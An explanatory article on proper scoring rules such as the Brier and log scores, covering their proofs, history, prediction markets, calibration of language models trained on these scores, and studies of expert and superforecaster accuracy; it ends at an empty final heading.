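# Proper scoring rules: the log score, the Brier score and judging probability forecasts

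## Why the Brier and log scores reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. For example, someone who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance gets a score once it has rained or stayed dry. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Such rules began in meteorology. Economists now use them to draw out people's beliefs, and websites that collect forecasts from the public use them to rank contributors. The two main rules are the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the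 Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score.

### Brier's score at the Weather Bureau

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to grade forecasts when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Forecasters could often raise their grades more easily by studying the grading scheme than by studying the weather, which Brier called "playing the system". For example, if a scheme counts correct calls, a forecaster who thinks rain is 30% likely should say "dry" every time, which hides the 30% estimate. Brier wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He doubted that one existed for forecasts in general, but thought he had found one for probability forecasts.

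On each of n occasions, exactly one of r classes of weather occurs. Write fᵢⱼ for the probability that the forecaster gave to class j on occasion i, and let Eᵢⱼ be 1 if that class occurred and 0 if it did not. Brier's score is

P = (1/n) Σⱼ Σᵢ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. The worst possible score is 2, which a forecaster gets by being certain of the wrong class. The forecast is then off by 1 for both the predicted class and the class that occurred, and each error adds 1 to the score.

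Brier illustrated his score with ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain, from a run in which it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another and said 30% every time would have scored 1 − (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.42. Nobody could have known the 30% figure beforehand, so the actual forecasts did better than a constant forecast chosen with hindsight. Saying 20% every time, which Brier assumed was the long-run climate figure, would have scored 0.44. A forecaster who recognized that the period was wetter than normal could therefore have improved the score slightly, from 0.44 to 0.42, without any idea which days would be wet. Ten forecasts are far too few to establish anyone's skill.

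For yes/no questions, most people now use a shorter form, (q − y)², where q is the probability of "yes" and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The gap on "no rain" equals the gap on "rain", so Brier's double sum counts the same error twice, and the short form gives half his score. His three figures become 0.095, 0.21 and 0.22 on this scale of 0 to 1. All Brier scores below use this scale.

The Bureau had already tried the score for several months on six-hour precipitation forecasts. Brier attributed the early complaints partly to misunderstanding and partly to disillusionment, because the forecasters had discovered how seldom they could predict rain with any confidence. He wrote that anyone who tried to beat the score by forecasting only probabilities of zero or one "is fooling nobody but himself".

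He showed only that, among forecasters who give the same forecast every time, the one who states the observed frequency gets the lowest score. The general claim is that a person's best policy on any single occasion is to state the probability they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of that claim to John McCarthy in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea further back, to I. J. Good in 1952, and the word "proper" to Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968.

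### A plausible rule that fails

One simple rule scores a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no, so forecasts closer to the outcome score higher. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* tests this rule on a fair die and the question "will it be a six?", for which the honest forecast is one in six, or about 17%. The table gives the average score over the six faces for three forecasts. The first two columns of scores follow Metaculus (which prints −0.51 for the last log score, though the exact value rounds to −0.50), and the Brier column applies the formula above.

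| Report | Probability given to the outcome (higher is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 | 0.153 |
| 17% | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.139 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 | 0.157 |

Suppose a forecaster who knows a die is fair must give the probability that it lands on six, and is scored by the probability they gave to what happened. The honest forecast, 1/6, has an expected score of 0.72. Forecasting 5% raises that to 0.80, and forecasting 0% raises it to 0.83, so this rule rewards dishonest forecasts. Under the log score and the Brier score, the honest forecast has the best expected score.

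A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a payment of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is a straight line in q, so unless p is 50%, it is highest at one end. Anyone who thinks the event less than 50% likely does best by reporting 0%, and anyone who thinks it more likely than that does best by reporting 100%. The absolute loss |y − q|, which Cosma Shalizi's teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list beside the squared and log losses, is 1 minus this payment and fails in the same way. Both rules encourage the categorical "rain" or "dry" forecasts that Brier was trying to avoid.

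### The proof for a yes/no question

A scoring rule is *proper* if, for every belief p, reporting q = p gives an expected score at least as good as any other report. It is *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse expected score. A flat fee paid regardless of the forecast is proper, since honesty doesn't reduce the payment, but it isn't strictly proper and gives forecasters no reason to be honest.

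Take the Brier score first. The forecaster thinks "yes" has probability p and reports q. With probability p the loss will be (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it will be q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot control p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Reporting p therefore gives the best expected score, and reporting any other q worsens the expected score by exactly (q − p)².

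For the log score it is easier to work with the log loss, which is the same number with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. The expected loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). That is negative while q is below p and positive once q is above it, so the loss falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards. Again there is a single minimum, at the honest report. Subtracting the loss at q = p from the loss at any other q leaves

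p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance but reports 90% worsens their expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.17. Reporting 81% worsens it by only 0.0001. The honest report gives the best expected score under both the Brier and log rules, but small departures from it barely change that score, so the incentive to get the last percentage point right is very weak.

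In the proof, p can be either the forecaster's own opinion or the real chance of the event. *Entropy and Belief Networks* (2013) calls the inequality behind the proof the "honesty condition" when p is the forecaster's opinion. If p is instead the real chance, the same inequality means that the correct probability has the best expected score. The inequality therefore supports using scoring rules both to get people to say what they think and to find out whose forecasts are closest to the truth. An honest forecaster can still be a poor one. For example, someone who believes an event has a 90% chance when the real chance is 50% will report 90% and have a worse expected score than someone who reports 50%.

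### Good's adviser, and why the logarithm

The statistician I. J. Good came to the problem from business decisions. He presented *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. According to its summary, the paper proposes a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and mentions a link to information theory.

A reader's notes on Good's collected papers, *Good Thinking* (2025), describe the case he had in mind. If an adviser tells a firm to adopt an invention and it fails, the adviser takes the blame. An adviser who wants to avoid blame may therefore recommend against a gamble that would be good for the firm. Good's remedy was for the adviser to supply the probabilities and the firm to make the decision and take responsibility for it.

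*Information Theory for Expectation Measures* (2025) describes a contract that rewards an adviser for giving honest probabilities by paying a fixed fee minus a constant times the log loss. With a $1,000 fee and a constant of $500, an adviser who believes an event has an 80% chance and says so will receive $888 if it happens and $195 if it does not, or $750 on average. If the adviser says 90% instead, the payment rises to $947 if the event happens, but the adviser owes $151 if it does not, and the average falls to $728.

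The Brier score would also reward this adviser for honest probabilities, so propriety alone cannot explain the choice of the logarithm. One reason comes from coding. An efficient code uses short strings for likely messages and long ones for unlikely messages, and the ideal length for a message of probability q is −log q. In the 2025 paper's version of the contract, the client needs to encode a text and relies on an expert for the probabilities of its letters. Bad probabilities make the encoded text longer, and the fee falls in proportion to that length, so the client and the expert both want the encoded text to be short.

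The logarithm also turns multiplication into addition. The probability of a whole week's weather is the product of each day's probability given the days before it, so a forecaster's log scores for the seven days add up to the log score for the week as a single forecast. The total is the same however the grader divides the sequence.

David Heckerman's *Heckerthoughts* (2023) states that, for questions with three or more possible answers and under some regularity conditions, the log score is the only proper rule, up to a linear rescaling, that depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. In a three-way election, the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability between the two losers. The result needs at least three outcomes because, on a yes/no question, the probability of one answer determines the probability of the other.

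### Surprise, entropy and the cost of misreporting

The log loss has a natural reading as surprise. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An event to which the forecaster gave 50% carries 1 bit of surprise when it happens, an event at 25% carries 2 bits, and one at 1% carries 6.6. (One unit of natural logarithm is about 1.44 bits.)

Forecasters who report honestly still expect some surprise, because they are uncertain. The expected amount is the Shannon entropy of their belief, which is 1 bit for a fair coin, zero for a certainty and 0.65 bits for whether a die lands on six (the −0.45 in the table, with its sign changed and converted to bits). No report can bring the expected loss below this entropy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra surprise they should expect if they misreport. Reporting a 5% chance of a six, for example, adds 0.13 bits per throw on average.

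The Brier score splits in the same way. The part corresponding to entropy is p(1 − p), or 0.139 for the die, and the part corresponding to the divergence is (q − p)². *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) defines two such parts for every proper rule, the loss from an honest report and the extra loss from any other report. A poor score can therefore come from a hard question as well as from a bad forecast.

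Swapping the believed and stated probabilities changes the log penalty but not the Brier penalty. The log penalty is 0.13 bits for believing 17% and saying 5%, but 0.09 bits for believing 5% and saying 17%. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by the statistician Leonard Savage which implies that, for yes/no questions, only the squared gap between the two probabilities (or a multiple of it) can have this symmetry.

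### One proper rule for every convex curve

Both rules are instances of a general recipe, which also shows how many others there are. It is simplest with scores where higher is better. Draw a convex curve G over the probabilities from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that bends upward like a hanging chain. Write G′(q) for its slope at the report q, and pay the forecaster

- G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the answer is yes
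- G(q) − qG′(q) if the answer is no

A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a score of G(q) + (p − q)G′(q). This is the height at p of the tangent to the curve G at q. Because G is convex, its tangents never rise above it, so the expected score is at most G(p). Reporting p achieves this maximum. If G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, no other report does, and the rule is strictly proper.

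Choosing G(q) = −q(1 − q) produces the Brier score with its sign reversed, and choosing G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is minus the entropy, produces the log score. Conversely, for any proper rule, the score that an honest forecaster expects is a convex function of the forecaster's belief, and this function generates the rule.

McCarthy characterised proper scoring rules for finite sets of outcomes in his 1956 paper "Measures of the value of information". Savage developed this characterisation in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous and extended it to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity, including continuous ones such as temperature.

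Proper rules correspond one-to-one with convex curves, up to trivial differences. *Proper local scoring rules* shows how any decision problem generates a proper rule. Suppose carrying an umbrella means a loss of 1 and getting soaked means a loss of 5, so the umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 20%. If the forecaster's report determines whether to carry it, and the forecaster's penalty is the resulting loss, then an honest report is optimal because it leads to the action with the lowest expected loss given the forecaster's beliefs. But reports of 30% and 90% lead to the same action and the same penalty, so this rule is proper but not strictly proper. Its curve consists of two straight lines that meet in a kink at 20%.

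Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding a constant, does not change which forecast has the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the added amount can even vary with the outcome, provided it does not depend on the forecast. Metaculus's Baseline score multiplies the log score and adds a constant so that 50% on a yes/no question scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% expects to score +28 by reporting 80%, +24 by reporting 70%, +21 by reporting 90% and −34 by reporting 99%.

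A nonlinear change of scale can stop a proper score from rewarding honest probabilities. Taking the square root of the Brier score on each question gives |q − y|, the absolute loss. Raising e to the power of the log score gives q when the answer is yes and 1 − q when it is no, which is the rule that failed on the die. Both operations keep the scores on a single question in the same order, but they can change which forecast has the best average over outcomes, and the proof depends on that average. Anyone who converts proper scores into prizes or ranks therefore needs to check the conversion as well as the score.

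### What the proof takes for granted

Weighting the two possible losses by p and 1 − p and minimising the total assumes that the forecaster wants only the best expected score. A contestant who cares only about finishing first, or an adviser who also fears blame, has a different goal.

The question must also resolve to y = 0 or y = 1 by a procedure that the forecaster can foresee. Otherwise, the forecaster is partly predicting how the judge will rule.

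This result also assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome, because both minimisations hold p fixed while q varies. If a published 90% chance of flooding leads a town to raise its levees, p changes with q, and the report with the lowest expected loss may differ from the probability the forecaster would have held in private.

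## Choosing between the log score and the Brier score

The log and Brier scores both reward honest forecasts, but they penalise confident mistakes very differently. The table shows each score's penalty when a forecaster calls an event likely and it does not happen.

| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
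| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.9 |

If a forecaster gives a 99.9% chance instead of 90% to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score rises by only 0.19, and it can never exceed 1. The log loss rises by 2.3 each time the forecaster cuts the probability of the actual outcome to a tenth, and it is infinite for someone who says 100% and is wrong.

The choice between the scores matters most for rare risks. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing this year and a forecaster says 0.1%. The mistake increases the expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 and the expected log loss by 0.014. If another forecaster says a fair coin has a 58% chance of landing heads, that mistake increases the expected Brier score by 0.0064 and the expected log loss by 0.013. The two mistakes are about equally serious under the log score, but the coin mistake is about 80 times worse under the Brier score. In a tournament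 with both kinds of question, a tenfold underestimate of the dam's risk would barely affect a forecaster's Brier ranking.

Under either rule, it takes many questions to tell which forecaster is better. Suppose that independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, and that one forecaster says 1% each time while another says 0.1%. The first forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error after about 1,100 questions under the log score and about 2,000 under the Brier score. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 events happens, in which case the overconfident forecaster is ahead under both rules.

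One way to choose is by the decisions the forecasts will inform. Any proper rule for yes/no questions is equivalent to a weighted sum of simple decisions like the umbrella example above, each with its own threshold for acting. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)). Under the log score, a decision that depends on whether a risk exceeds 1% therefore counts about 25 times as much as one that depends on whether it exceeds 50%. Someone who might evacuate the valley below the dam has good reason to prefer the log score.

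### Arguments for the log score

Metaculus says, roughly, that it uses the log score because it wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where the log score is more sensitive than the Brier score.

Another argument for the log score is locality. With three or more possible answers, it is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the right one. Suppose one student gives the right answer 60% and a single wrong answer 40%, while another gives the right answer 55% and three wrong answers 15% each. On Brier's original scale of 0 to 2, where lower is better, the first student scores 0.32 and the second scores 0.27, so the second does better despite giving the right answer a lower probability.

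Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, checked how often this happens, using five years of midterm exams from a Stanford course in which 1,030 students had put probabilities on four possible answers to each question. The instructors had used the log score. Rescoring the exams with the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to Brier's, hardly changed the overall ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.991 between total scores. On one question, however, 28% of the class would have been involved in a case where a student scored no better than a classmate who had put less probability on the right answer. Bickel thought instructors would struggle to defend such marks.

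A difference in total log score also measures how strongly the events support one forecaster over another, which a difference in Brier score does not. Suppose a client thinks two forecasters are equally likely to have the right probabilities. If one then finishes 2.3 points ahead in total log score, the events were ten times as likely under that forecaster's probabilities as under the other's, and the client should favour that forecaster by ten to one.

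Locality does not distinguish the log score from the Brier score on yes/no questions. The reasons to prefer the log score for these questions are that it can be interpreted as a measure of evidence and that it is sensitive to differences between probabilities near 0% and 100%.

### Arguments for the Brier score

The main attraction of the Brier score is that it is bounded. Over 100 questions, one miss at 99.9% adds 0.07 to the average log loss and 0.01 to the average Brier score. Always saying 50% would give averages of 0.69 and 0.25, so the miss adds a tenth of that amount under the log score and a twenty-fifth under the Brier score. That gap is tolerable, but it grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty. A single 0% forecast for something that happens, perhaps through a typing error, makes the average log loss infinite, and no later forecasts can bring it down.

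Some users of the log score accept this consequence. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes a course in which students who give 0% to a right answer must drop the class or take an F. Students can avoid this by signing a "safe harbor statement", which replaces any zero with a small probability of their choosing. The justification is that nobody sitting a timed exam should rule out having made a mistake, and that no amount of evidence can revise a probability of zero.

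The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the log score is too sensitive to small differences between probabilities near zero. He also proposed an axiom, which Bickel calls neutrality, that swapping the believed and stated probabilities should leave the expected penalty unchanged. Savage had shown that only the quadratic rule has this symmetry on yes/no questions, and Selten proved the same for questions with more answers. The log score doesn't have this symmetry. Suppose one engineer puts the dam's risk at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. The second engineer's expected log penalty is 0.014 if the first is right, but the first's is only 0.007 if the second is right.

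Neutrality makes sense for a referee who has no reason to favour either of two theories, but an organisation worried about disasters may prefer a rule that penalises overconfidence more than excess caution.

### What a floor does to the log score

A common compromise is to cap the log penalty, for instance by scoring any probability below 0.1% as if it were 0.1%. The worst possible log score is then −6.9. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the capped rule is no longer proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance does better to say 0%. If the event happens, both forecasts score −6.9, and if it doesn't, 0% scores slightly better.

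The incentive to misreport extends somewhat above the floor. Anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27% gets a better expected score by saying 0%, because the cap makes the penalty for false certainty so small.

Clipping the forecast avoids this. If the grader moves forecasts outside the range from 0.1% to 99.9% to the nearest limit before scoring either outcome, then 0%, 0.05% and 0.1% all earn the same score. The rule remains proper, but it is not strictly proper at the extremes, because forecasters score the same whether they report a risk of one in two thousand or one in a million. A forecasting site where very small risks matter therefore needs a very low limit, and has to accept the large penalties that come with it.

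### A market that pays in log scores

The log score can also run a prediction market. In an ordinary betting market, a trader needs someone willing to take the other side. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, replaces that person with a formula. The market always displays a probability for each outcome, and anyone may change these probabilities. A trader who moves the probability of outcome i from rᵢ to rᵢ′ receives, if i happens,

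b ln(rᵢ′ / rᵢ)

where b sets the size of the stakes. This is b times the change in log score that the trade made. A negative amount means that the trader pays.

Suppose b is $100 and the market shows 50% on a yes/no question. A trader who moves it to 70% gains $33.65 if the answer is yes and loses $51.08 if it is no. If the trader believes the probability is 70%, the expected profit is $8.23, the highest of any move. A second trader who then lowers the probability to 60% loses $15.42 if the answer is yes and gains $28.77 if it is no.

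The sponsor pays for this, but its cost doesn't grow with the number of trades. Each trader starts from the previous trader's final probabilities, so the intermediate terms cancel and the total depends only on the first and last probabilities. After the two trades above, the sponsor owes $18.23 on a yes and collects $22.31 on a no. The sponsor loses the most when traders end up certain of the right answer. In a market that starts with n equally likely outcomes, that loss is b ln n, or $69.31 here. If the sponsor starts from its own uneven probabilities, its maximum expected payment is b times their entropy.

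A practical benefit of locality is that a conditional bet doesn't move the price of its condition. Consider a bet that it will rain on Tuesday given that it rains on Monday. If Monday is dry, the bet is cancelled, so the trader must neither gain nor lose. Under the log rule, the payoff in each outcome depends only on that outcome's own probability. A payoff of zero therefore means that the probabilities of all the dry-Monday outcomes stay the same, so their sum and the price of rain on Monday do too.

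Under the quadratic rule, the payoff for each outcome depends on the probabilities of all the others, so keeping the dry-Monday payoff at zero generally requires also moving the price of Monday's rain. Hanson proves that with three or more outcomes only the log rule avoids this. Under the log rule, a specialist on Tuesday's weather can therefore trade without changing the prices set by a specialist on Monday's. The sponsor can also offer bets on every combination of days for no more than the cost of covering each day separately, though updating so many prices can be very hard computationally.

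### Training on log loss

Language models also learn from the log loss. In pretraining, a model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model to reduce its average log loss on the tokens that came next.

This pushes the model towards calibration. Suppose tokens that it gives a 90% probability turn up only 70% of the time. Lowering those forecasts to 70% would cut the loss by 0.15 per token, so further training should close the gap if the model can make the correction. But the resulting probabilities describe text, so if most documents repeat a myth, a well-calibrated model of those documents will give the myth a high probability.

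The argument also assumes a steady supply of new examples. Image classifiers typically train on the same labelled pictures many times. Once a classifier labels them all correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident, which makes it overconfident on new pictures. Chuan Guo and colleagues documented this overconfidence in 2017 and found that rescaling the network's outputs by a single number, chosen on pictures it had not trained on, worked well as a remedy.

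Post-training creates a different problem for chat models because it changes the objective. Developers reward answers that people prefer or that a checker marks correct, and neither reward is a proper score for probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's confidence on exam questions closely matched its accuracy and post-training weakened the match.

Grading by accuracy alone encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right should guess. Accuracy also ignores how sure the model was. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two forecasters who assign probabilities of 60% and 100% to an event with a true chance of 60%. Both predict "yes" and are right 60% of the time, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

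Chat models are no longer all poorly calibrated. Yang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi that had settled by October 2025. They grouped forecasts of similar probability and measured calibration error as the average gap between the forecasts in a group and how often the events happened. Strong models typically had errors of 0.05 or less, while weaker models had errors from 0.06 to 0.2. The market's own prices had an error of 0.069.

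### Proper scores as rewards

A developer who wants honest probabilities from a model can use a proper score as the training reward. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule matters. They trained copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions drawn from the news, using a different strictly proper rule for each copy. Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the outcome by the length of the whole probability vector, and two rules from the "beta" family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%. The table gives the results on 965 test questions.

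| Reward | Calibration error (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.043 | 0.1653 | −0.513 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.1648 | −0.519 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.1680 | −0.527 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.1677 | −0.522 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.1731 | −0.554 |
| No training | 0.110 | 0.1861 | −0.559 |

Training with any of the rules improved the Brier score, and the choice between log and Brier made little difference to it. The log-trained and Brier-trained models each came first on the score they were trained with, but the Brier-trained model's lead of 0.0005 disappeared when Turtel and colleagues ran both conditions with three random seeds. The log-trained models then had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. They were also still better calibrated on average (0.043 against 0.066), although one of them did worse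 than one of the Brier-trained models. Beta(8,8) did worst, perhaps because only about 28% of the events happened and its reward is least informative at low probabilities.

This evidence comes from one base model and one dataset, with a single run per rule in the main comparison. The researchers also clipped forecasts at 0.1% and 99.9%, which removed the extreme penalties that most distinguish the log score. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software built the dataset. For now, the results give good reason to train on a proper score, but they are only weak evidence for choosing the log score over the Brier score.

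### How dividing by the spread distorts the reward

A proper reward can still produce dishonest forecasts if the training algorithm rescales it. In GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, the model answers each question several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which is harmless. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this division can lead the model to give dishonest forecasts.

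Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half of the model's answers say 65% while the other half say 75%. If the event happens, the log scores are −0.43 and −0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If it doesn't, they are −1.05 and −1.39, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the lesson from a "no" more than twice as much as the lesson from a "yes". Ye and colleagues derive the probability that the algorithm then rewards, for large groups. It is proportional to

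(true chance of the outcome) / (standard deviation of the rewards if it happens)

For "yes" this gives 0.7/0.07, for "no" 0.3/0.17, and after scaling them to sum to one, the rewarded forecast is about 85%.

When the model's answers lie close together around a forecast q, the algorithm rewards odds roughly equal to the true odds multiplied by the odds of q. If the true chance is 70%, this target is always higher than the current forecast, so the model keeps moving towards 100%. The same approximation holds for the Brier score, so switching rules doesn't help.

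Bereket and Leskovec (2025) saw this happen in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. In a simulation where the model could answer anything from 1% to 99%, standard GRPO drove its forecasts to 99% whenever the true chance was above half and to 1% whenever it was below. They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy barely differed, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

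Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several answers, where the distortion can also flatten forecasts or shift probability between answers. They tested it on GLM-4.5-Air, a model that searched a news archive before forecasting. When the reward was the Brier score, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, on Brier's 0 to 2 scale. When the reward was the log score, it scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, on the same scale. Part of the gap under the Brier reward came from unusable answers, but both gaps remained significant on questions that both versions had answered properly.

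Their full system, AlphaBet, omits the division and trains the model to forecast each event on several dates before it settles. It improved GLM-4.5-Air's score on one test from 0.731 to 0.626, close to the 0.624 of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic. To find the source of the gain, the researchers gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, and the trained model scored about 0.06 better. When they kept the model the same and replaced the untrained model's articles with AlphaBet's, scores improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

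### What AI forecasting tests use

ForecastBench and Prophet Arena grade AI forecasters with the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score. The Brier score gives stable averages but hides errors about rare events. On Prophet Arena, which Yang and colleagues built on Kalshi questions, the five models they highlight scored between 0.184 and 0.219, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. A model that habitually put 1% risks at 0.1% would worsen its average score by less than 0.0001, far too little to notice among scores like these.

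An average log score reveals that habit sooner, but it can hide how well a forecaster usually does. An average loss that is 0.07 higher over 100 questions could come from slightly worse judgement throughout or from one 99.9% forecast that turned out wrong. On questions with several answers, the log score also doesn't depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the wrong ones. When a test publishes its individual forecasts, readers can compute both scores and see which questions account for the difference.

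## Reading a track record and comparing forecasters

An average Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split it into three parts. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Suppose group k holds nₖ of the N forecasts, all at probability qₖ, and the event happened in a share oₖ of them. If ō is the base rate across all N, then

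Brier score = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(qₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Murphy called the first term reliability. It measures calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. The second term, resolution, measures how far the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and higher is better. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the questions.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 50 events, of which 5 happen, and an 80% chance to each of another 50, of which 35 happen. The observed shares are 10% in the first group and 70% in the second, and the base rate across all 100 events is 40%.

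- Reliability: 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1)² + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01
- Resolution: 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.4)² + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09
- Uncertainty: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16. Perfect calibration would have improved it only to 0.15, so this forecaster can improve mainly by learning more about the events.

A skill score expresses a forecaster's Brier score, here 0.16, as an improvement over a reference forecast. Always forecasting the base rate of 40% would have scored 0.24, so the skill score is 1 − 0.16/0.24, or one third. Good calibration alone is a weak recommendation. The base-rate forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the events happened, but they have zero resolution and wouldn't help anyone decide which of the hundred events to prepare for.

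### When the parts mislead

The decomposition works best for one question asked repeatedly, such as whether it will rain. On a mixed list, its results can depend on how the questions are worded. Suppose the fifty 80% questions asked whether ministers would keep their jobs, and someone rewrites them to ask whether the ministers will lose their jobs. The same beliefs now produce 100 forecasts of 20%, of which 5 + 15 = 20 come true. The Brier score is still 0.16, but calibration is now perfect, and resolution and skill against the base rate have both fallen to zero.

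*Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) deals with this by averaging the parts over many ways of matching up the answers to different questions. A simpler remedy for yes/no questions is to measure skill against a constant 50% forecast, which rewording doesn't affect. In the example, that skill is 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 36%, under both wordings.

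Small groups of forecasts also make people look worse calibrated than they are. If a perfectly calibrated person spreads 100 forecasts evenly over ten levels from 5% to 95%, luck alone produces an average reliability term of 0.017, which is more than the 0.01 in the example.

Pooling all forecasts has the opposite problem, because errors in different subjects can cancel out. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but some very consequential areas showed systematic bias.

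### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied these measures to political experts' forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible answers: things would stay as they were, go up or go down. Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately, using Murphy's approach.

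One of his baselines gave each answer the same probability. The experts beat this baseline on discrimination, because it has none, but their calibration was so bad that overall they did little or no better. Simple rules that extrapolated recent trends did at least as well as the experts, and formal statistical models did clearly better. Nate Silver, in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), reports that about 15% of the events the experts called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they said were certain to happen did not.

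In his next study, Tetlock looked for people who could do better. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament that began with five research teams. The teams had to give daily probabilities for hundreds of questions about elections, conflicts, markets and disease. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training. After each year they named the top 2% or so "superforecasters".

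Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that in the first year, the future superforecasters averaged 0.25 on Brier's 0 to 2 scale and everyone else averaged 0.37 (0.125 and 0.185 on the 0 to 1 scale). That gap overstates the difference in skill, because the project chose the superforecasters for having done well that year. The later years are better evidence. The gap grew, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. But by then the project had put them in teams together, so their later scores also include the benefit of good teammates.

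The random assignment gives cleaner estimates for ordinary volunteers. A tutorial of about an hour improved Brier scores by roughly 10%, and teams were about 23% more accurate than individuals. These percentages are the same on either scale.

Superforecasters aren't necessarily more accurate than specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, using 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. The groups were about equally accurate overall.

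### Keeping score at home

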